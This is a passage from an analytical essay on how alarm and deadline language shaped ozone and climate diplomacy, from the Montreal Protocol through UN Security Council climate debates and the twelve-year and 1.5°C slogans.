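The protocol also restricted trade with countries that did not join. Its members agreed to ban imports of products containing the controlled chemicals from those countries after a few years, and to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. Without these rules, a company could have moved its CFC factory to a country outside the treaty and kept selling to everyone else. The restrictions also reduced the advantage of free-riding. A country that stayed out would still benefit from a healthier ozone layer, but it would lose access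 to markets, and the loss would grow as more countries joined.

Poorer countries needed other reasons to join. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population were responsible for more than 90 percent of CFCs. Benedick remembers an Indian diplomat telling him, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Sunstein adds that skin cancer from ozone loss mainly threatens people with light skin, so some of these countries may have seen little benefit in joining. The protocol let developing countries increase their use of the chemicals up to a set level for ten years before they had to make cuts. Richer countries also helped pay for the change through what Benedick calls the first global environmental fund.

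The negotiators made the cuts easier to tighten than to cancel and had expert panels regularly review the evidence. These provisions soon proved useful. In March 1988 an international scientific panel confirmed that CFCs and halons were causing the Antarctic hole, and that ozone had also thinned over North America, Europe and other populated regions. In London in 1990 the members agreed to end production and use of CFCs by 2000. By then the European Community was pressing for a clear timetable, and ICI had come to see substitutes as a business opportunity. Over time the list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than 90. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the protocol with halting 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals.

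### How climate change became a catastrophe

In a 1979 report to the US National Academy of Sciences, a group led by the meteorologist Jules Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would cause about 3°C of warming, give or take 1.5°C. Allan calls this the first quantitative prediction of global warming aimed directly at policymakers. Governments took up the issue only in 1988, by which time the estimate had barely changed.

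For much of the 1980s, experts used the same uncertainty to support opposite policies. In a 1983 report for the National Academy, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that people had always adjusted to changes in climate and that rich countries could probably do so again. The report concluded that too much was unknown to justify strong action. An EPA report that year treated uncertainty as a reason for caution, warning that changes nobody anticipated could be "catastrophic". It called a cost-benefit comparison of preventing climate change and adapting to it "little more than guesswork". In Allan's reading, the two sides differed less over the science than over whether human societies are adaptable or fragile.

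The idea of nuclear winter helped scientists argue that the atmosphere was fragile. In 1982 Paul Crutzen and John Birks argued that smoke from the fires of a nuclear war would block sunlight and could almost eliminate farming in the Northern Hemisphere. The astronomer Carl Sagan warned in 1983 of "a real danger of the extinction of humanity". Earlier accounts of nuclear war had focused on blast and radiation, which are worst near the explosions, but a nuclear winter would change the atmosphere and starve people far from any target. Once people accepted that human technology could do this, they could more easily believe that industrial pollution might also slowly make the atmosphere deadly.

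Some of the same scientists worked on several of these problems. Crutzen, for example, later shared a Nobel Prize with Rowland and Molina for work on ozone. Allan, drawing on the historian Paul Edwards, argues that nuclear winter and other atmospheric controversies gave scientists a vocabulary and practice in using it politically. Allan infers this influence mainly from themes the texts share, so the case is plausible but circumstantial.

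The Toronto statement made the comparison with nuclear war and also emphasized the unknown, warning that "unanticipated and unplanned change" might become the main non-military threat to international security. This supports Allan's claim that scientists won attention by stressing a catastrophe whose form nobody could predict. A European Commission report soon quoted the security warning at length, and in September 1988 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, also spoke of an "experiment" with the planet. These similarities show that politicians found the language useful, though some may have been looking for a way to express a concern they already had.

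Scientists also became more confident in the 1980s that warming was coming. At a 1985 meeting in Villach, Austria, they concluded that gases other than carbon dioxide accounted for about half of existing warming, so the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide might arrive as early as 2030. Allan accepts that this finding motivated the scientists but notes that it got little press coverage. The climate scientist James Hansen, whose testimony drew wide attention in 1988, also expressed greater certainty, telling reporters it was "time to stop waffling" because there was strong evidence that the greenhouse effect had arrived. The Toronto statement included forecasts too, such as a sea-level rise of about 30 centimetres, and possibly 1.5 metres, by the middle of the 21st century. At the same time, scientists stressed that nobody knew how bad warming could get. Allan shows that this uncertainty was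 prominent in the 1988 message, but not that it mattered more than scientists' growing confidence that warming was coming.

### The climate panel and the 1992 convention

In 1988 two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess climate research. That year's alarm about the climate had less to do with its founding than the date suggests. In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, Benedick said he had proposed such a body in the summer of 1987, a year before the Toronto conference. He thought governments would find a large and diverse group of scientists more credible than the small, largely self-selected group then producing climate assessments. Some officials in the Reagan administration who opposed environmental regulation also liked the idea, because they hoped it would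 give governments more control over the science. Some environmentalists opposed it because they feared political interference.

Allan gives a similar account of the American debate. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not written the Villach report, and the administration responded by backing an intergovernmental panel. A group of senators found this response too weak and sponsored a law requiring the government to prepare policy options. The conference and the hot summer probably helped the panel win wide support, and the UN General Assembly endorsed it that December. But some of its early supporters wanted to slow action, so its creation is not good evidence that governments had accepted the warning.

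The Toronto participants also asked for an international convention on the atmosphere, to be ready for a UN conference in 1992, and a World Atmosphere Fund partly funded by a levy on fossil fuel use in industrialized countries. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, but without the binding cuts that would have made it costly. By 1990 the European Community had committed itself to returning its emissions to the 1990 level by 2000. The United States strongly resisted quantitative limits, so the convention expressed only an aim of returning to earlier levels by the end of the decade. The United States then became the first industrialized country to ratify it.

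The convention's stated objective is to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, and to do so soon enough for ecosystems to adapt, food production to continue and economies to develop. Allan points out that this accepts some warming and seeks to slow it. Uchaev and Kvartalnov present the climate debates of 1987 to 1992 as a second example, after atomic energy, of policymakers treating a threat to humanity as something it can live with indefinitely. The convention's wording fits their theory, but many of the same governments had just agreed to eliminate CFCs without giving up the system of sovereign states. The expense of replacing fossil fuels could explain a weak climate treaty even if officials did not tend to see such threats as permanent.

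Climate negotiators followed the ozone treaties in agreeing on general aims first and specific duties later. The Villach scientists had recommended the Vienna Convention as a model. Governments added the Montreal Protocol to that convention after only two and a half years, but they took five years to add the Kyoto Protocol to the climate convention. The Kyoto Protocol set binding targets for industrialized countries, and the United States never ratified it. Agreeing on general aims first gave governments a forum for negotiating cuts, but it did not lower the cost of making them.

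### How far the comparison goes

Alarm helped put ozone depletion and climate change on the international agenda, but governments made demanding commitments only on ozone, where the remedy was cheap and the treaty gave reluctant countries reasons to join. DuPont could develop substitutes for CFCs, but nobody in 1992 had a similarly easy replacement for coal, oil and gas. The United States led on ozone while the European Community resisted, and on climate their positions were reversed, so neither a general American hostility to environmental treaties nor a general European openness to warnings can explain both cases. Sunstein argues that each government mostly followed its own view of what it would gain and lose.

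The strongest reason for caution is that ozone and climate differ in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of language. *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"* (Magraw, 2008), a reply to Sunstein by a former US official, notes that climate change involved far more uncertainty and a much wider range of human activities, and that it divided countries more sharply into short-term winners and losers. Even if the two warnings had used the same words, the results would probably have differed. The comparison therefore cannot establish how much weaker either treaty would have been without the alarm. It does show that likening a danger to nuclear war was not enough to secure costly commitments.

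Magraw also denies that cost-benefit analysis drove American climate policy. In his experience, policy came from bargaining between agencies with different legal duties and values, and later from political hostility to regulation and international law. This is a good objection to the idea that officials simply consulted a calculation, especially since the EPA had called such calculations guesswork in 1983. But officials did not need a precise figure to see that changing a country's energy supply would be harder than changing its spray cans. Several of Magraw's own explanations, such as the number of activities involved and politicians' ties to the oil and coal industries, concern what the remedy would cost and who would pay. He also joined the government only in March 1992, two months before governments adopted the convention, so his testimony mostly concerns later decisions.

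Studying the ozone talks avoids part of this problem, because it follows one danger over time. In 1985 American officials warned of a sudden collapse, and European governments dismissed them. By 1990 the same governments wanted to eliminate CFCs. In the meantime, scientists had established the cause of the ozone hole, and companies had found that they could sell substitutes. The warning was alarming from the start, so its wording alone cannot explain the change. But the evidence and the substitutes arrived too close together to tell which mattered more.

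Benedick concluded instead that exaggeration did lasting harm to the climate cause. He recalled that advocates of ozone protection generally avoided sensational claims, whereas some climate campaigners, especially in Europe, spoke of *Klimakatastrophe* (climate catastrophe). Magazine covers showed the Eiffel Tower or the Empire State Building half under water. When the summers after 1988 were more normal, public interest faded, and Benedick believed that the exaggerations had strengthened industry's resistance. His view is compatible with Allan's account, since the same images could attract attention one year and damage credibility the next. But Benedick's contrast is too simple, because European officials had also accused his own government of spreading panic about ozone. That accusation lost its force when scientists confirmed the damage within three years. Climate scientists who warned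 about the middle of the next century could not expect such quick confirmation.

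## Climate change at the UN Security Council, 2007–2021

The 1992 climate convention gave almost every government a place in talks that proceed by consensus. In 2007 Britain brought climate change to the UN Security Council, which has only 15 members. Five of them (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) are permanent and can each veto a resolution. The other 178 members of the United Nations can ask to speak in the Council's debates but cannot vote. Governments face the same choice between a broad forum and a powerful one when dealing with other dangers, including AI, which the Council discussed in September 2026.

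If the Council finds a "threat to the peace" under Article 39 of the UN Charter, it can impose sanctions or authorize force, and its decisions bind every member. It is therefore the closest thing to an audience that could act on a warning made on behalf of humanity. McIntosh, in a thesis on the Charter, argues that climate change already meets the Article 39 standard and that the Council should order states to act. The Council has never used Article 39 in this way, so Murphy, writing on international law and the climate, concludes that climate change has not yet been fully securitized.

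The Council had taken up an unusual subject before. In January 2000 the United States had it debate the effect of HIV/AIDS on peace and security in Africa. Until then, governments had seen the disease mainly as a public health problem, according to Security Council Report's *Energy Security and Climate* (2007). The political scientist Sabrina Arias writes in an essay for Columbia's School of International and Public Affairs that attention and funding then rose dramatically, while malaria and tuberculosis, which the Council did not take up, received much less. But most developing countries lost their say, and the Council's approach sidelined the economic and human rights sides of the epidemic. The comparison between diseases is rough because HIV/AIDS also had a large activist movement and was killing people in rich countries, so nobody can say how much of the funding came from the change of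 frame.

### The debate of April 2007

On 17 April 2007 the British foreign secretary, Margaret Beckett, chaired the Council's first debate on climate change. According to the United Nations (2007), 55 countries signed up to speak, a record for a debate on a general theme. Beckett argued that an unstable climate would worsen some of the main causes of conflict, such as migration and competition for resources. *UN Attacks Climate Change as Threat to Peace* (Associated Press, 2007) reports that she asked, "What makes wars start?" and listed fights over water, food production and land.

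Beckett wanted a fuller understanding of the danger to strengthen decisions made elsewhere, and did not ask the Council to order emissions cuts. She said she had been Britain's lead climate negotiator for five years and was "the last person" who would want to undermine the convention, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *5663rd meeting* (2007). According to Rasheed (2023), in *Small Island Developing States and climate securitisation in international politics*, Britain hoped to lead the negotiations before the 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen, and saw the link to security as a way to gain attention and push other governments to commit themselves.

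Many developing countries objected to discussing climate change in the Security Council. China's delegate said the Council lacked the "professional competence" to handle the issue and was the wrong place to reach widely acceptable decisions. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, the main alliance of developing countries, complained that the Council was encroaching on bodies in which every state had a voice. The United Nations' *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change on Peace* (2007) also records a different view from some of the poorest and smallest states. Congo shared the Group of 77's concerns but wanted the Council to sound the alarm and leave the details to others. Papua New Guinea, on behalf of the Pacific Islands Forum, said climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations, and called the Council "the paramount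 international forum available to us".

The 2007 debate ended without an agreed document. *Climate change and environmental security* (Detraz and Betsill, 2009) compared it with earlier climate negotiations and found that it had not changed how governments talked about the climate. Both drew on a broad discourse of "environmental security", which the paper distinguishes from one centred on environmental conflict. Detraz and Betsill thought a later shift towards the conflict discourse would make an effective global response harder to find.

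### Weak wording and practical progress

The Pacific islands next tried the General Assembly, where all 193 members vote. Fulori Manoa, a scholar of Pacific diplomacy, describes the effort in Griffith University's *The Pacific Small Island Developing States (PSIDS)' early advocacy on climate*. The island diplomats negotiated for a year, and the draft's title changed from "Climate change and security" to "Climate change and its possible security implications". The Assembly adopted the draft without a vote in June 2009, with more than 100 states co-sponsoring it. Manoa concedes that the text could have been stronger.

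Germany organized a second Council debate in July 2011, where UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon told members that climate change was itself a threat to international peace and security. The Council agreed only on a presidential statement, which, according to the United Nations, expressed concern that the possible effects of climate change could in the long run aggravate certain existing threats. Ten years later, this was still the Council's only agreed decision on the general link between climate and security (Maertens, 2021, *Climatizing the UN Security Council*). The Council held further open debates in 2018, 2019 and 2020. In 2019, India's delegate warned that talk of security could set states competing when they needed to cooperate, and that "it brings the wrong actors to the table".

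Governments found it easier to agree about particular places. In 2017 the Council passed a resolution on the Lake Chad region that named climate change among the causes of instability there. According to *Fighting an existential threat* (van Schaik, Sarris and von Lossow, 2018), Russia voted for it and later accepted that climate could be one driver of specific conflicts. In *Climate Change in the UN Security Council*, Scartozzi (2022) examined about 83,000 Council documents from 2001 to 2021, partly by computer, and likewise found that high-level discussions had stalled but climate risks had entered the Council's daily procedures and operations. Officials were acting on these risks in small ways that did not require governments to agree on what kind of threat climate change was.

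### The veto of December 2021

In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed what would have been the Council's first general resolution on climate and security. What's In Blue's *Climate Change and Security* (2021) reports that the negotiations were difficult. The draft described the effects of climate change as "a key risk to global peace, security, and stability" and asked the secretary-general to make climate risks a central part of the UN's conflict prevention work. Arias's essay presents the draft as making bolder measures possible, including sanctions, but Ireland's delegate called it "modest first steps" that would apply to conflicts already on the Council's agenda.

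On 13 December, twelve members voted for the draft resolution, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained (UN Security Council, *8926th meeting*, 2021). Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed, although 113 states had co-sponsored it.

Russia's delegate, Vassily Nebenzia, objected to a "generic, automatic connection" between climate and security. He said it would distract the Council from the real causes of wars and let Western countries shift the blame for the effects of colonial rule. He also called the draft "a ticking time bomb", because climate change affects every country and the Council could use it as a pretext to put almost any of them on its agenda. India objected mainly to who would decide, saying that many Council members were the largest historical emitters and that the draft would give a few states "a free hand". It also accused rich countries of using the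 security debate to hide their failure to deliver money they had promised under the convention. China's delegate said that the path from climate change to conflict was "far from clear" and warned against treating climate change as a security issue. But China then suggested that the Council use its authority to monitor whether developed countries kept their climate promises, so it objected partly to what others wanted to use the Council for.

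Kenya voted for the draft but shared some of these doubts, so they may not have been only a pretext for other interests. Its delegate recalled that some of the draft's strongest backers had supported the weakening of earlier commitments at the climate conference in Glasgow a month before. He asked what they could promise in New York that they could not have promised in Glasgow.

Supporters of the draft used the decisive-moment frame freely. Ireland's delegate said that time was "not on our side", and Britain's said three times that countries must act now. These appeals did little to answer the opponents, who accepted that climate change was serious but disputed which body should deal with it. The vetoed text called mainly for analysis and planning, and would not have committed any of the large emitters to cut emissions.

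### Who uses the security frame

Securitization theory suggests that the states in most danger should be the keenest to call climate change a security threat. Arias (2022), in *Who Securitizes?*, proposes instead that states favour the frame that gives them more control over the agenda. If climate change moves to the Council, the five permanent members gain, because they always have a seat and a veto there. A small island state might gain attention but would lose influence. Small island developing states had 38 of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, but in 2021 they had only one of the Council's 15 seats, held by Saint Vincent and the Grenadines.

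Arias tested this with speeches on climate change from the General Assembly's annual meetings between 1970 and 2014, using a machine-learning model to identify those that securitized the issue. The Security Council's permanent members were 5.4 percentage points more likely than other states to securitize it, and small island states were 6.4 points less likely. These differences are large given that most states did not use this frame. Security concerns made up a little over 15 percent of the climate debate, and Arias concludes that the debate as a whole was not securitized.

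The results depend on what counts as securitizing. Arias notes that states mentioned dangers such as rising seas, but not in a way that suggested a role for the Council. Under this definition, a president can tell the Assembly that the sea is submerging the country without fully using the security frame. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, chose Arias's study as a hard case for testing how well AI models classify political texts, partly because even specialists find climate securitization difficult to define. Across 14 studies, they found that the models and human readers tended to disagree over the same texts, which points to ambiguity in the texts or the coding rules. This is a reason to trust the direction of Arias's findings more than the exact figures.

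The motive is harder to establish than the pattern. Permanent members have large armed forces and intelligence services, which could lead them to discuss many problems in terms of security even if they weren't thinking about control of the agenda. An average for all five also hides their differences. Britain started the Council's debates, whereas China opposed them from the beginning and Russia vetoed the 2021 draft, even though all three would gain control over the agenda. Arias argues that permanent members hold back because they worry about the Council's legitimacy and avoid extending its role without broad support. This explanation fits 2007 better than 2021, when most UN members had co-sponsored the draft. Russia and China may have expected Western governments to make more use of the new agenda than they would themselves.

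### Island states that wanted the Council

Several studies of island diplomacy seem to contradict Arias. Van Schaik and colleagues report that small island states lobbied strongly in the Council from 2007, when the Maldives warned of "the death of a nation". Nauru asked in 2011 for a UN special representative on climate and security. In 2015 Samoa's prime minister asked the Council to set aside a day each year for the security of small islands (Center for Climate & Security, 2015). Manoa explains that the Pacific states were dissatisfied with the lack of action under the convention and wanted to use the one main UN body whose decisions bind member states. They persisted even though others told them this was risky. Tang (2025), in *Securitising Climate Change*, also counts securitization among the ways Pacific states shaped the global response.

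The two sets of findings partly describe different things. Arias measured how often all small island states used the frame in Assembly speeches over 45 years, most of them before the Council first discussed the climate. The other studies concentrate on Pacific states, which were unusually active, and on meetings about security, where the subject naturally comes up. Rasheed also finds that island states joined the Council's debates cautiously. They wanted security to include food, health and the economy, and worried that an ill-defined role for the Council could undermine the climate convention.

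Still, agenda control cannot be the whole explanation. About 30 of the 38 small island states co-sponsored the 2021 draft, which would have strengthened the Council, where they had almost no votes. Arias's account does help explain why they asked so little of the Council. In 2007 the Pacific Islands Forum wanted it to keep the problem under review and consider what happens to a state's legal rights when it loses its land, but did not expect it to join the treaty negotiations. Island states have used whichever body offered something at the time. For their campaign to limit warming to 1.5°C, they relied on the convention. After the International Court of Justice ruled in July 2025 that states must act to limit warming, they said they would take the ruling to the General Assembly, where, as Newsday notes, no state has a veto.

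### Acting for humanity through a council of fifteen

India's fear of giving a few states a free hand is a practical version of Hobson and Corry's worry that existential security could serve dominant interests, with "a global security elite" pursuing it within the existing hierarchy of states. Speaking of a single endangered humanity also obscures that some people caused far more of the danger and others will suffer far more from it. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* adds that claims made on behalf of the whole world often conceal who is making them, which lends moral authority to narrower interests. Powerful states can use this critique too. Russia presented its veto as protection for the 80 countries that had not co-sponsored the draft, though most of them had no vote in the Council and could not have overruled Russia if they had disagreed.

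The Pacific states reply that a weak country needs a body that can make strong countries act. An island that has contributed almost nothing to global warming cannot stop it by cutting its own emissions, and a consensus process lets the largest emitters block agreement indefinitely. *Climate change at the UN Security Council* (2025) similarly argues for treating climate change as a threat to peace in order to protect Pacific and Caribbean islands.

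This reply is persuasive about the convention's weakness but less so about the Council's strength. China, the United States and Russia are among the largest emitters, and each could veto any order to cut its own emissions. The Council could more easily impose measures on states without a veto, including poor countries already at war. Kenya's delegate, who saw this difficulty, supported the draft in 2021 and called on the Council to have the courage to deal with the major emitters as well. He also hoped that reform would one day give permanent or veto-holding seats to the countries that climate change harms most.

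## Last chances, deadlines and emergencies in climate politics, 2009–2026

While the Security Council argued over whether climate change belonged on its agenda, governments kept negotiating over emissions under the 1992 climate convention. They meet each year at a Conference of the Parties, or COP, and politicians often describe the most important of these meetings as a last chance. They did so insistently before COP15, held in Copenhagen in December 2009. Two years earlier, governments had agreed to decide at that meeting what would follow the Kyoto Protocol's first round of binding targets, which ended in 2012.

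### The countdown to Copenhagen

In London on 19 October 2009, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, told negotiators from the major economies that they had "fewer than 50 days to set the course for the next few decades" (Brown 2009). If they failed and emissions kept growing, he said, "no retrospective global agreement in some future period can undo that choice", and by then it would be "irretrievably too late". Brown extended the period at stake to "the next 50 years and more" in a newspaper version published the next day, *We have fewer than fifty days to save our planet from catastrophe*.

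The speech is an almost pure example of the decisive-moment frame, but it also made detailed proposals. Brown asked for binding caps on developed countries' emissions, suitable national measures in developing countries, and $100 billion a year in public and private climate finance by 2020. The economist Nicholas Stern had calculated that annual emissions needed to be about 44 billion tonnes in 2020 to keep warming to 2°C. Brown said countries' existing offers would bring them to between 46 and 49 billion, which left another 4 or 5 billion tonnes to cut.

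The conference's Danish hosts gave up on a treaty within four weeks. In mid-November Denmark's prime minister, Lars Løkke Rasmussen, told Asia-Pacific leaders in Singapore that Copenhagen should produce a political agreement and leave the legal text for later. President Barack Obama supported the plan. Brown's deadline had therefore lost much of its force before the conference opened.

About 120 heads of state and government attended the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. On the last night, Obama and the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted the short Copenhagen Accord. It recognized the goal of keeping warming below 2°C, invited countries to list their own targets, and included the goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing countries. Bolivia, Venezuela, Sudan, Tuvalu and a few others rejected it. Because the conference needed consensus to adopt the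 nonbinding accord, it only "took note" of it.

Participants blamed one another. Brown complained that a handful of countries had held the talks to ransom. His climate secretary, Ed Miliband, wrote that China had vetoed two long-term goals, a 50 percent cut in global emissions by 2050 and an 80 percent cut by developed countries. Together, the two goals implied a limit on emissions from developing countries such as China. If developed and developing countries each emitted 50 units, halving the world total would leave 50. Developed countries would still emit 10 after their cut, leaving 40 for developing countries. Developing countries would have to emit a fifth less than before while their economies were growing fast.

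The American position was also weak. Obama offered to cut emissions by about 17 percent from 2005 levels by 2020, in line with a bill that had passed the House of Representatives but not the Senate. Any treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate. The political scientists Robert Falkner, Hannes Stephan and John Vogler argued in 2010 that governments should stop pursuing a single comprehensive treaty and build up smaller agreements instead.

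These explanations are all compatible with everyone having believed that the danger was serious. Some of the strongest language about survival in Copenhagen came from opponents of the accord. Lumumba Di-Aping, the Sudanese diplomat who chaired the Group of 77, said that it asked Africa to sign a suicide pact. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money on offer to thirty pieces of silver. Brown had used the threat of catastrophe to argue for compromise, but Di-Aping and Fry thought this compromise would leave their people to die, and they used the same threat to argue against it. Convincing others that survival is at stake may therefore lead them to reject an agreement rather than accept it.

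Governments kept negotiating after the supposed last chance at Copenhagen. The United Nations records that a year later, in Cancún, they formally adopted the 2°C goal and agreed to review whether it should be 1.5°C. In 2011 they set up a working group to negotiate a new agreement by 2015.

### Paris and the 1.5°C campaign

The leaders who opened the Paris conference in November 2015 sounded much like those of 2009. The French president, François Hollande, told them that the stakes of an international meeting had never been so high. Obama quoted Martin Luther King's warning that there is such a thing as being too late, and said that hour had almost come for the climate. Two weeks later governments adopted the Paris Agreement without a vote. It entered into force within a year, and by 2025 it had 195 parties.

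The main change since Copenhagen was a 2013 agreement that each country would choose its own contribution before the Paris conference. In November 2014 the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced their targets together. By the time leaders gave their opening speeches in Paris, more than 180 countries had submitted pledges, which contained most of the promised emissions cuts.

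The Paris Agreement legally requires countries to submit a new pledge every five years, each more ambitious than the last, but they choose the numbers. This allowed Obama to join without asking the Senate. On the last day of the talks, American lawyers noticed that the draft said developed countries "shall" adopt economy-wide emissions targets, which might have created a legal duty requiring the Senate's consent. The French hosts changed the word to "should". China and India also found it easier to accept pledges they had written themselves than a share of a global emissions limit.

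Alarm explains little of the difference between Copenhagen and Paris, since leaders were alarmed at both. Better preparation, cheaper wind and solar power, and the understanding between the United States and China explain more. Paris also succeeded by a lower standard. Brown had wanted binding caps at Copenhagen, and Paris would probably have failed too if governments had still insisted on them.

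Language is more likely to have influenced the temperature goal. Small island states were already asking for a 1.5°C limit before Copenhagen, where their delegates and supporters chanted "1.5 to stay alive". The slogan linked a claim about survival to a number that negotiators could put in an agreement. Caribbean campaigners revived it in 2015, and in Paris the foreign minister of the Marshall Islands, Tony de Brum, assembled a "high ambition coalition" that included the European Union and the United States. The Paris Agreement commits governments to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

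The islands had almost no economic power to offer in return, so the moral force of their appeal probably mattered. But the goal was also easy for large emitters to accept, because it assigned no country a specific share of the work. Rich countries also got something in the conference decision, which states that the agreement's article on "loss and damage", the harm that people can no longer adapt to, gives no basis for liability or compensation. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) recall in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* that 1.5°C seemed more of a rhetorical aspiration at the time. The goal's main effects came later, through a scientific report that governments requested in Paris and then through a court.

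### Where "twelve years" came from

In Paris, governments invited the IPCC to study warming of 1.5°C, and the panel published its report on 8 October 2018. *The Guardian* reported it under the headline "We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN", and within months politicians and protesters were saying that scientists had given humanity twelve years.

Asayama and colleagues trace the 12-year figure to the IPCC's estimate that, at the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, or 12 to 34 years after 2018. The slogan kept only the early end of this range. The IPCC had put warming so far at about 1°C and the current rate at about 0.2°C a decade, which gives a central date of around 2040. The estimate also did not give a date after which action would be useless.

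A second number in the report supports the slogan better. In the IPCC's scenarios for keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45 percent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050, meaning that people then remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. It was fair to summarize the report as saying that the world had twelve years to nearly halve its emissions if it wanted to stay within that limit, but not that it had twelve years left before catastrophe.

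### Protest, declarations and policy

Asayama and colleagues write that headlines about a twelve-year deadline sparked the school strikes, the protests of the British group Extinction Rebellion and the UK Parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. The dates only partly support this, because the school strikes and the emergency declarations both began before the IPCC report that prompted the headlines. Greta Thunberg, then 15, began her strike outside the Swedish parliament on 20 August 2018, seven weeks before the report and after a very hot summer, to demand that Sweden comply with the Paris Agreement. The suburban Melbourne council of Darebin had declared a climate emergency in December 2016. The deadline did give both movements a simple message as they grew. Organizers counted more than a million school strikers worldwide on 15 March 2019, and several million that September.

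British officials took up the word "emergency" after the protesters did. Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that the government declare a climate emergency, blocked roads and bridges in London for over a week in April 2019, and Thunberg addressed members of Parliament on 23 April. Scotland's first minister declared an emergency on 28 April. On 1 May the House of Commons approved, without a vote, an opposition motion declaring one. Ireland's parliament followed that month, Canada's House of Commons in June and the European Parliament in November.

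In June 2019 Britain became the first major economy to make net zero by 2050 a legal duty. The government had begun the process that led to this costly commitment before the Commons declared a climate emergency on 1 May. In April 2018, before Thunberg's strike, the energy minister, Claire Perry, said that the government would ask its official advisers to review the country's long-term target once the IPCC had reported, and it did so a week after the report came out. The advisers recommended net zero by 2050 on 2 May 2019, the day after the Commons vote, so they must have written their advice before it. The Commons motion had called for net zero before 2050, but the government chose the advisers' date. The protests may well have made the law easier to pass and harder to oppose, but they did not put it on the agenda.

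A climate emergency declaration can require very little of a government. On 18 June 2019, the day after Canada's House of Commons declared a climate emergency, the Canadian government approved the expansion of the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. The declaration had not ruled the project out, and the cabinet argued that revenue from the pipeline would pay for clean energy. The British motion did not give ministers exceptional powers or suspend normal procedure. In terms of securitization theory, these parliaments accepted the claim that the danger was extreme but not the exceptional measures that are supposed to follow.

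More than 2,000 national and local governments had declared climate emergencies by the early 2020s. Simply comparing their later policies with those of governments that made no declaration would be misleading, because councils that declare an emergency tend to have voters and leaders who already care about the climate, and would probably have done more anyway. A fair test would compare places that had similar policies and politics beforehand, and would look at budgets and emissions as well as plans.

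The effect on cooperation between governments was weaker still. China, the United States, India and Russia did not declare national emergencies. In December 2019, three months after the largest strikes, governments met in Madrid for COP25 and postponed a decision on rules for international carbon markets because they could not agree, even though public attention to the climate had rarely been higher. The young people who had drawn that attention lived mostly in democracies that were already relatively willing to act, and they had little influence over the governments that were holding back.

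### The case against deadlines

Asayama and colleagues, a group of geographers and policy researchers, published the best-known criticism of this language in 2019. They first explain how experts turned the vague aim of avoiding "dangerous" climate change into a date. Governments began by defining danger as a temperature limit. Scientists then found that peak warming rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so any temperature limit implies a fixed remaining "carbon budget". Dividing that budget by current annual emissions gives the time left, which institutes in Canada and Germany display on countdown clocks.

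The clock's end date looks more exact than it is. It assumes that emissions continue at their current rate, so it moves whenever that rate or the estimate of the remaining budget changes. Suppose that the remaining budget is 400 billion tonnes and the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate the budget lasts ten years. If emissions instead fall in a straight line to zero over twenty years, the same budget lasts the full twenty years.

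The IPCC found, in a passage the International Court of Justice later quoted, that "every increment" of warming makes several hazards worse at once, so the impacts do not all arrive on a single date. Even if governments miss 1.5°C, 1.6°C is still better than 1.7°C. Campaigners who present 1.5°C as a cliff edge therefore give people a reason to stop trying once the world has passed it. Some parts of the climate system may have real thresholds, but nobody knows exactly where they are, and such uncertainty matters greatly in laboratory games about shared catastrophes.

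Asayama and colleagues also expect deadlines to lose credibility when a predicted disaster fails to appear. An early example is Brown's statement in his speech that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear in 25 years. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had made a matching claim, that they might be gone by 2035. In January 2010, a month after Copenhagen, the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated. Opponents of climate policy emphasized the mistake, although it did not affect the panel's main conclusions.

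Another deadline expired in 2020. In 2017 seven prominent figures in climate policy, led by the former UN climate chief Christiana Figueres, published an essay called "Three years to safeguard our climate". Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) quotes their warning that if emissions were still rising or even level after 2020, the Paris goals would become "almost unattainable". Emissions fell during the pandemic and then rose to new records, so the deadline did not produce the turning point they wanted. It is hard to find evidence that this damaged them or their cause, perhaps because few people outside climate policy remembered the deadline.

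A tight deadline can also encourage governments to look for more time. Asayama and colleagues cite psychological research in which people who were short of something concentrated on it but also borrowed too much. They suggest that governments could "borrow" time by redefining success, so that warming may pass 1.5°C as long as it later comes back down. Another way would be solar geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight, which would cool the planet without reducing emissions. Emergency language could help justify geoengineering or more authoritarian government.

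The evidence for these predictions is mixed. The psychological studies tested individuals, so their findings may not apply to governments. No government has used a climate emergency declaration to start spraying particles or suspend elections. The prediction about redefining success has held up better. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025), the average temperature in 2024 was about 1.55°C above pre-industrial levels. One year above 1.5°C does not break the Paris goal, which refers to a long-term average, but in October 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the world could no longer avoid overshooting it. Many officials now speak of a temporary overshoot.

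Asayama and colleagues add that deadlines alarm mainly those who are already worried and alienate others. Survey experiments can test this claim better than an essay can. They wanted the IPCC to reject the 2030 deadline openly. Myles Allen, one of the IPCC report's lead authors, had already warned protesters against the twelve-year slogan.

### What dates are good for

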